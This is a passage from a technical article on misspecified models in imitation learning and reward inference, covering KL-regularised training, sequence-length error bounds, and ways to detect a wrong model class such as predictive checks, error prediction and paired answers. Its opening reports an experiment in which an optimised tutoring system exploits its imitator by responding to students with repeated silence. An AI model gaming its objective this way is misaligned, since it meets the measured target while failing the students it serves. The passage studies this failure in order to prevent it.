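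A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour the imitator would produce roughly once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would respond to a student with repeated silence, so the system was probably further from human behaviour than from the imitator. The experiment supports the claim that optimisers can exploit simple behaviours to which an imitator still assigns some probability. It does not confirm the full theorem, and the researchers say that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

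Their solution is to penalise divergence from the imitator that asks. If that imitator has kept the correct model, it never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the person.

This solution again depends on realizability. In the traffic example, the imitator assigns a probability of 0.987 to driving on. A system that always drives on therefore diverges from the imitator by only $-\log 0.987 = 0.013$ nats per green light, even when an officer is signalling and its divergence from the person is infinite.

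### Errors that grow with the length of a sequence

The traffic example treats each choice separately, but an imitator's actions often affect what it sees next. A car that drifts slightly may reach a position the human driver never visited, where its predictions are worse. The same problem occurs in language models because each generated token becomes part of the input for the next one.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study how misspecification affects this. They compare whole sequences with the squared Hellinger distance $D^2$, which is zero when two distributions match and has a fixed maximum. If $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator and $\hat\pi$ is the learned model, they look for guarantees of the form

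$$D^2(\hat\pi, \pi^*) \le C \cdot \min_{\pi \in \Pi} D^2(\pi, \pi^*) + (\text{error that vanishes with more data}),$$

where $\Pi$ is the model class and the minimum is the error of its best member. Under realizability that minimum is zero, and earlier work showed that ordinary training on the log-loss then gives an error that does not grow with the sequence length $H$. Under misspecification, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that $C$ can grow in proportion to $H$, and without further conditions it can even be infinite.

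For example, suppose we compare two models that imitate sequences of 1,000 tokens. The first is perfect except in one context out of 1,000, where it gives each correct token a probability of 0.1. The second is perfect except on one crucial token in every ordinary sequence, to which it gives a probability of 0.135.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sequences that go wrong | 0.1% | 86% |
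| Average extra log-loss, 1,000 tokens | 2.3 nats | 2.0 nats |
| Average extra log-loss, 100 tokens | 0.23 nats | 2.0 nats |

With 100 tokens, training on the log-loss correctly selects the first model. With 1,000 tokens, the first model's rare failures add so much to its loss that training selects the second, even though the second nearly always goes wrong. With enough data, a Bayesian posterior would favour the same model, since it also favours the smallest KL divergence.

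Rohatgi and colleagues show that the data contain enough information to avoid this, because a method called the $\rho$-estimator keeps $C$ constant. It compares pairs of models on whole sequences and limits how much any one sequence can count, so a few disastrous ones cannot decide the result. But searching over pairs of large models is impractical. Changes to the log-loss that need less computation can remove other weaknesses and keep $C$ roughly proportional to $H$. No method that adds up separate losses for each token can do substantially better in general.

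They also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can reduce $C$ much further for a simple family of models with fixed features. When there are only two possible tokens, a polynomial-time method can divide the growth by any chosen constant, but the computation required rises steeply with that constant.

These are worst-case results. In the construction behind the limit on token-by-token methods, the best model's error is $2^{-H}$, so even $H$ times that error is tiny for long sequences. The proof rules out a general guarantee but does not show that language models make large errors for this reason. Rohatgi and colleagues cite experimental work in which misspecification is a suspected cause of growing errors, and their theory makes that explanation more plausible.

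### Why watching may not be enough

Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, argue that an imitator that cannot copy an expert has to interact with its environment. It will make some mistakes whatever it does, and demonstrations do not show which ones are serious. Their examples include robots whose bodies differ from a human's and self-driving cars that cannot recognise hand gestures at intersections.

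In the traffic example, suppose that driving past an officer is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly at a green light. Always driving on then does an average of $0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 10$ units of harm per light, while always stopping does only 0.99. The imitator's best available policy is therefore to stop at every green light, although the person stops at only 1% of them. The imitator could not learn this from watching the person, however long it watched, because the person's recorded choices would be the same even if driving past an officer did no harm.

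This is consistent with the $\rho$-estimator, which needs no interaction, because that method only guarantees an error within a constant factor of the best available model's error. Over 1,000 green lights, every model that ignores the officer will almost certainly differ from the person at least once. Even the best one is therefore nearly as far from the person as the Hellinger distance allows, and the guarantee puts almost no limit on the error.

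Interaction does not make the problem easy either. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues use a result by Jia and colleagues to show that, in some environments, a learner choosing among $N$ policies needs a number of queries proportional to $N$, even if it can ask for the long-term value of any action under the expert's policy. $N$ can be as large as $2^H$ in a task with $H$ steps, so a task with 30 steps could require about a billion queries.

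They therefore add a condition on the policy class. At the states the expert visits, the learner's policies must be able to achieve nearly as much improvement as unrestricted actions could, whatever the reward function. Their algorithm learns a reward that distinguishes the expert's behaviour from the learner's, then improves the policy by trial and error from chosen starting states. Under this condition, the error from misspecification grows in proportion to $H$ rather than $H^2$, as in the bad case.

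The choice of starting states also matters, because a robot gains little from practising from the middle of an expert's backflip if it can never get that far by itself. In simulated robot tasks, including a maze where a barrier blocked the learner from following the expert's path, the algorithm did better when it started from states the learner could reach. These experiments do not test whether the method works for imitating people in open-ended settings.

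### Wrong models of what people want

Inverse reinforcement learning systems try to infer a person's goals from their actions instead of copying the actions. This requires a model of how people act on their goals. If that model is wrong, the system can become confident about the wrong goal.

Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and waits until the last day. The system is given the unpleasantness of the work and infers how much she values finishing it. One version assumes that she acts optimally apart from random noise. An optimal person who cared about the paper would start at once, so after six days of waiting this version assigns a very high probability to Alice not caring. Another version allows that she may give too much weight to immediate comfort, and it never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

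When Alice finally does the work, the first version infers that her actions are very noisy, because it cannot represent procrastination. Its estimate of how much she cares returns to roughly where it began. The model in the example of the alternating person likewise counted a pattern it could not represent as aleatoric uncertainty.

Good predictions do not rule out this mistake. In another of their examples, someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that models the person as enjoying boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. One that represents the goal could predict every day correctly, but a few small errors elsewhere in its model would make it look worse than the first system.

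Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove two contrasting results about how errors in a human model affect the reward inferred from it. The first is that an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce a huge error in the inferred reward. For any dataset with continuous actions, they construct a person whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the assumed model in every situation, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest value possible. The person's behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

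The second result requires that the log-probability of each action curves downwards as a function of the reward parameters, at least at some rate $c$. Let $\theta^*$ be the true parameters, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ the person's behaviour and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed model. Then, on average over datasets,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big],$$

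where $s$ is a situation the person encounters. If $c = 0.5$ and the average divergence is 0.01 nats, the expected squared error is at most 0.04. A better human model then guarantees a lower limit on the error. Hong and colleagues found the same encouraging pattern in simple grid worlds and a lunar landing game, with both simulated biases and data from real people. They also describe a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, so it does not always hold outside contrived cases.

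The bound offers little reassurance about Alice, because her behaviour is far from the assumed model. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2024) work out exactly how far behaviour can depart from an assumed model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a chosen limit. They are more pessimistic than Hong and colleagues, concluding that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. The two groups disagree partly about which assumptions are reasonable, since Hong and colleagues rule out the worst cases by assuming smooth behaviour and a uniquely identifiable reward.

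### Large trained networks

Nobody has shown that a large network fails in the way the traffic example describes. The calculation is exact for a simple model with one unknown probability, but a large network with rich inputs may well learn to recognise an officer. It may still miss some other distinction that matters to people, because the inputs omit that distinction or because the network never learns it during training.

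Asking for help is also harder to implement in such networks. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to approximate their cautious imitator efficiently enough to be practical. They suggest an ensemble as a possible first step, but would hesitate to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covered all the relevant alternatives. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* doubts that an ensemble would cover them, because networks trained by the same procedure tend to behave alike, especially as they get larger. This fits the earlier finding that ensembles of wider networks disagree less, and suggests that several networks could miss the same distinction and never ask about it, but nobody has tested that directly with a human demonstrator.

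Experiments show that an overconfident imitator can interfere with later training. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) used an imitator whose average action reached 60% of the best possible performance, and varied only the variance of its predictions. As the variance approached zero, the KL penalty and the training gradients grew explosively, and performance stalled or collapsed. If two Gaussians have the same variance and their means differ by 0.1, the KL divergence between them is 0.5 nats when the variance is 0.01 and 5 nats when it is 0.001. The experiment set the variance by hand, so it doesn't show how often imitators become overconfident on their own. Unstable training is easy to notice, but an imitator that misreads 1% of situations can train smoothly and look accurate on average.

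## How can a user detect that the model class is wrong?

Obvious tests can fail to show that a model class is wrong, because they group situations in the same way as the model does. Take the imitator that cannot see a signalling police officer. At every green light it drives on with a probability of 0.99, although an officer is signalling drivers to stop at 1% of them. Over many lights, its average log-loss is

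$$-0.99 \log 0.99 - 0.01 \log 0.01 = 0.056 \text{ nats}.$$

The same formula gives the entropy of the imitator's predictions, so a user who compares the two numbers will conclude that the imitator is exactly as uncertain as it should be. The imitator also looks perfectly calibrated, since it predicts that the person will drive on 99% of the time, and the person does. The user can see the error only by sorting the lights by whether an officer was there.

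| Green lights | Predicted chance of driving on | Actual frequency | Average log-loss (nats) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 99% | 99% | 0.056 |
| No officer | 99% | 100% | 0.010 |
| Officer signalling | 99% | 0% | 4.605 |

After this sorting, very little data is enough to detect that the model is wrong. If the model were right, there would be a 1 in 10,000 chance of the person stopping at both of two signals. A useful check therefore needs a distinction that the model doesn't make, and the methods below differ in where they get it.

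### Comparing simulated data with real data

Gelman and Shalizi recommend posterior predictive checks, which test whether a fitted model can produce data that look like the real data. The user draws a parameter value from the posterior, simulates a dataset of the same size as the real one, and computes some statistic $T$ from it. Repeating this many times shows which values of $T$ the model typically produces. Statisticians often summarise the comparison as a p-value,

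$$\Pr\big(T(y^{\text{rep}}) > T(y) \mid y\big),$$

where $y$ is the real dataset and $y^{\text{rep}}$ a simulated one. A value very close to 0 or 1 means that the real data would be surprising under the model.

Everything depends on the choice of $T$. For the person who strictly alternates between A and B, a natural first choice is the number of A's, and another is the number of times the person repeats the previous choice. After 1,000 choices, the model of independent choices gives these results:

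| Statistic | Real data | Simulated mean | Simulated standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Number of A's | 500 | 500 | 22 |
| Number of repeated choices | 0 | 500 | 16 |

The model passes a check on the number of A's, which its one parameter was free to match. It fails a check on the number of repeated choices. The observed count is more than 30 standard deviations from the model's predicted mean, and the probability that a simulated dataset contains no repeats is below $10^{-300}$. Even after ten choices, that probability is only about 1 in 700.

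Gelman and Shalizi use the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test to explain the difference. Passing a test counts in a model's favour only if a wrong model would probably have failed it. Log-loss is not a severe test here either, because it is about 0.693 nats on both real and simulated choices.

A user can't detect the unseen officer from the number of stops, but might from their timing. Suppose officers work in shifts, so that the 100 stops among 10,000 green lights come in ten runs of ten. Then 90 stops directly follow another stop, while the model would typically produce about one such case. The user could see that the model is missing something even if nobody had recorded the officers. If officers instead appear at random and nobody records them, no statistic can distinguish the data from those of a person who stops at random.

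A check can also show how to repair a model. In a study of US state legislatures, Gelman and King first assumed that redrawing electoral districts shifted partisan bias by a constant amount. They had no rival model in mind, but a graph of the fitted model against the data showed that this assumption was wrong. Bias before an election predicted later bias much better in states that had not redrawn their districts. With the revised model, they reached a different conclusion, that redistricting mainly reduced partisan bias instead of helping one party.

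Some statisticians object that these checks miss too many real faults. With enough data, though, almost any model fails some check. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) handles this by setting a tolerance. It compares simulated and observed group averages for three statistics, including how often participants switch between options. A model passes on a statistic if more than 97.5% of the simulated averages lie within 0.05 of the observed one. The independent model of the alternating person would fail, since the real switch rate is 1 and the simulated rate is 0.5. But a driving model that never stopped at green lights would pass on its stopping rate, since 0 is within 0.05 of the observed rate of 0.01. The tolerance has to reflect how much harm an error does as well as how common it is.

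### Checks on large language models

A language model makes predictions but has no separate posterior from which a user could draw parameters. Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024), in *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, get around this by having the model extend the dataset. The user puts some examples of a task in the prompt, samples a new example from the model, adds it to the prompt, and repeats this many times. The resulting long dataset can stand in for a parameter value because it leaves little doubt about which version of the task the model is simulating. With that dataset in the prompt, the user compares the model's log-loss on real held-out examples with its log-loss on new simulated ones.

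Jesson and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with unlimited imagined data, this gives the same p-value as an ordinary posterior predictive check. They tested the method with large language models on tables, images and text. In one example, Llama-2 7B classifies film reviews well, but its answers are random on average when judging whether two medical questions mean the same thing. Because this version of the check uses log-loss, the models of the alternating person and the unseen officer would both pass it.

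A simpler check on an imitator is to run it on its own output. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B that Binz and colleagues trained on human choices from 160 psychology experiments. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) compared how well Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from their real history with how it behaves when the history consists of its own choices.

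In one task, one option paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped after 50 trials. Centaur predicted the reference data, which came from a simple simulated learner, better than the original Llama did. But when Centaur made its own choices, it adapted less clearly to the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the same option to the end. In another task, people explore more when they have more choices left to make. Centaur predicted the human choices about as well as a specialised model, but its own choices did not show this effect.

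Namazova and colleagues explain the gap with a model that usually repeats the previous choice. If people rarely switch, it predicts most trials correctly, even though it does not respond to rewards at all. As in the traffic example, good average prediction hides the failure because the informative moments are rare.

However, the result depends on the task. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that Centaur's developers report that its free-running behaviour matches human behaviour well on a different decision task. A failed simulation also does not prove that the model class is too small, because poor training or small errors that build up over a run could cause the failure.

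### Training a second model on the errors

The user does not have to guess the right statistic if another model can learn where the errors are. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, propose this under the name direct epistemic uncertainty prediction. The user runs the trained model on held-out examples, records its loss on each, and trains a second model to predict that loss from the input. Subtracting an estimate of the noise leaves the estimated epistemic uncertainty:

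$$u(x) = \underbrace{e(x)}_{\text{predicted loss}} - \underbrace{a(x)}_{\text{noise}}.$$

If both estimates are accurate, $u(x)$ under squared error is the squared error of the predicted mean, including any bias that all ensemble members would share. Under log-loss, it is the KL divergence of the true distribution from the predicted distribution.

The difficulty is estimating the noise level, which can't be taken from the network itself. The network's noise estimate can absorb error in its predicted mean, as shown earlier, and subtracting that estimate would then leave no error to detect.

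Lahlou and colleagues describe three ways to choose the noise estimate $a(x)$. If the user knows that the data contain no noise, $a(x)$ is zero. If the user can measure the outcome several times at the same input, as biologists do with repeated experiments, the variance of those measurements estimates the noise. Otherwise the user can still set $a(x)$ to zero, but the result is then an upper bound on epistemic uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues advise treating an ensemble's disagreement as a lower bound, so the two numbers together could give a rough range.

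Lahlou and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar inputs. They set the noise to zero. To give the second model examples of failure, they repeatedly trained the classifier on some of the classes and recorded its errors on the rest. For a ResNet-18, the rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual error was 0.43, compared with 0.38 for a deep ensemble. The two methods recognised the unfamiliar photographs equally well. When the task was to predict how well pairs of cancer drugs work together, the second model's estimates also followed the actual errors more closely than the other methods' estimates did.

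These gains are modest, and the second model can lack the same information as the first. If its only input is also the colour of the traffic light, it will predict a loss of 0.056 nats at every green light. Given a camera image that shows the officer, it could learn to predict about 4.6 nats when the officer signals and 0.01 otherwise. But it would need held-out data with enough of these signals, and a thousand green lights would include only about ten.

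### Asking the same question twice

Two independent answers to the same question make it possible to measure the error without knowing the noise. Code the answers to a yes-or-no question as 1 and 0, and let $p$ be the true probability of "yes" for some input and $\hat p$ the model's prediction. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - \hat p)^2\big] = p(1-p) + (p - \hat p)^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(y_1 - \hat p)(y_2 - \hat p)\big] = (p - \hat p)^2.$$

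The difference between a single answer and the model's prediction includes both noise and the model's error. If we take two independent answers to the same question and multiply their differences from the prediction, the noise averages out over many such pairs and only the squared error remains.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. Suppose a model predicts a 50% chance that a broken bone needs a cast for each X-ray in a large group. Every scan may be ambiguous, or half may clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it isn't, with the model unable to tell them apart. With one doctor's opinion per scan, the opinions split evenly in both cases, but with two opinions per scan, the doctors disagree half the time in the first case and never in the second.

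The same idea works for the officer who appears at random, a case that posterior predictive checks could not detect. Suppose we can observe two drivers independently in exactly the same situation. Both stop if an officer is signalling and drive on otherwise, so among 500 pairs we would expect about five in which both stop. If each driver instead stopped at random 1% of the time, independently of the other, we would expect 0.05 such pairs.

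Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, build this into training. Their network predicts both answers and may use the first when predicting the second. A network that already has the right probabilities gains nothing from the first answer, so any benefit from this "cheating" reveals missing knowledge. The estimated error variance for an answer $y$ is

$$V(y \mid x) = \hat p(y \mid x)\,\big[\hat p(y_2 = y \mid y_1 = y, x) - \hat p(y \mid x)\big].$$

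In the traffic example, the predicted chance of a stop rises from 0.01 to 1 once the first driver has stopped, so $V = 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0099$. This equals the model's average squared error. Johnson and colleagues prove that $V$ equals the squared error on average if the predictions for pairs are calibrated, even if the network cannot represent the true source.

In one experiment, image classifiers were trained on pairs of human labels, and about 50 labels per image were used to calculate the true error. A harder version added classes and scrambled the centre of each image.

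| Method | Estimated variance, standard task | Actual squared error | Estimated variance, harder task | Actual squared error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Best pair-prediction network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error almost tripled on the harder task while its estimate stayed the same. The pair-based estimate was close to the true value on both tasks.

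Johnson and colleagues also applied the method to an imitator that sees less than the experts it copies. In a small grid world, experts take shortcuts across a frozen lake, avoiding an unsafe patch that the imitator can see only half the time. They trained an 85-million-parameter transformer on pairs of expert routes that shared the same unsafe patch. An ordinary imitator would sometimes cross the patch when it was hidden. With the new method, the imitator crossed the lake when it could see the patch and went around the lake when it could not.

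The method decides which actions to allow by dividing the probability of an action by its probability after the first expert has taken it. If this ratio is $C$, then on average the chance that the expert would never take the action is at most $1 - C$. For driving on at a green light, $C = 0.99/1$, so the bound is 1%, which is exactly right. The frozen-lake experiment rejected actions with a bound above 5%, a limit at which the driving imitator would still drive past every officer. A limit below 1% would make it ask for help at every green light, because it cannot tell which lights have an officer.

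The guarantees also require calibrated predictions for pairs, which are harder to achieve for text. Johnson and colleagues trained a 19-million-parameter language model to describe digits of $\pi$. The rate of false statements mostly stayed within the bound, but the ratio $C$, which should never exceed 1, sometimes reached about 10,000. They left tests on large models to future work.

Collecting more than two answers per example can reveal more about how the true probabilities vary. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that, as the number of answers $k$ grows, the resulting description approaches the full distribution of these probabilities, with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$. Two answers are enough to separate noise from ignorance if we measure uncertainty by variance-like quantities. However, the number of examples needed for their simplest correction procedure grows like the number of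 possible labels to the power $k$.

Independent answers can also be impossible to get. Ahdritz and colleagues note that a patient's health outcome happens only once. A person asked twice may remember their first answer, so someone who strictly alternates will say A and then B. Asking two different people avoids this, but the method then treats differences between people as part of the noise, which may be wrong if the goal is to imitate one particular person.

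### Reporting a set of distributions

Some researchers would replace the single predicted distribution with a set of them, called a credal set. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, uses the example of a die with a cloak over faces 1 and 2. If the die is fair, each visible face has a probability of 1/6, and the two hidden faces share 1/3. An observer who doesn't know how that 1/3 is split can say only that the probability of a 1 is between 0 and 1/3.

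Manchingal's random-set neural network makes predictions of this kind by assigning probability to groups of classes as well as single ones. Ten classes can form 1,013 groups of two or more, so the network uses only a selection, such as 20 groups in some CIFAR-10 experiments. Manchingal reports that the network is more robust and detects unfamiliar inputs better than traditional methods, and also adapted the approach to Llama 2.

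A set of models protects the user only if it contains the truth. The cautious imitator described earlier uses such a set, but none of its models allows for an officer's signal. A network that learns the width of its set from the same inputs can fail in the same way.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, addresses the problem that an agent cannot represent its whole environment. Each hypothesis is a set of distributions, which can describe some regularities and leave everything else open, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. For example, a hypothesis could include every distribution in which at most 2% of green lights require a stop, whichever lights those are. The hypothesis then contains the truth even though no model recognises officers. But if a missed signal does enough harm, the worst case at each light is that it requires a stop,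 so the agent may have to be very cautious. The theory is mainly mathematical and does not by itself provide a way to train a large network.

### Looking for data that no simulation resembles

In amortized inference, researchers train a network on simulated datasets so that it can later produce a posterior for real data almost instantly. If reality differs from the simulator, the network receives data unlike anything in its training. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to detect this. One network compresses each dataset into a few summary numbers. Training, which needs no real data, pushes the summaries of simulated datasets towards a known distribution such as a Gaussian. The user then measures how far the summaries of the real data are from that distribution, and a large distance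 warns that the simulator may be wrong.

Schmitt and colleagues give the example of a model of reaction times that leaves out occasional slow responses from people whose minds wander. A fast network and a careful sampler gave almost the same posterior when the model was correct, but their posteriors differed considerably when the data included mind wandering. Schmitt and colleagues warn that the network's posterior can look reasonable in such cases, and that a posterior predictive check is then unreliable because it starts from the wrong posterior. This objection applies when the approximation fails. In the example of the alternating person, the posterior was exact and the check worked.

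The new detector can miss a wrong model class because it uses only the information that the summaries preserve. A network needs only the number of A's to infer the probability of an A from independent choices. The alternating person chooses A 500 times out of 1,000, which is well inside the simulated range, so the detector could fail to flag the mismatch. Schmitt and colleagues show that their method also works with summaries chosen by hand. A user could therefore add the number of times a choice repeats the previous one, but this again requires someone to suspect the pattern.

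### What each method needs

| Method | What the user must supply | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior predictive checks | A statistic that reflects the missing pattern | Language models, including free-running tests of a 70-billion-parameter imitator |
| Error prediction | Held-out examples of the situations that matter, and the noise level | Image networks up to ResNet-50 |
| Pair prediction | Two independent answers to each question | Transformers with up to 85 million parameters |
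| Credal sets | A set wide enough to contain the truth | Image networks and Llama 2 |
| Detectors for amortized inference | A simulator, and summaries that reflect the difference | Models in biology, psychology and epidemiology |

Paired answers are the best option when nobody knows what the model is missing, because the user doesn't have to guess it in advance. They narrow the search for the missing factor but don't identify it. In the traffic example, a user could watch recordings of the roughly five cases in 500 where both drivers stopped at a green light, and would probably notice the officer. The user could then collect more examples with officers and give the imitator an input that shows the officers.
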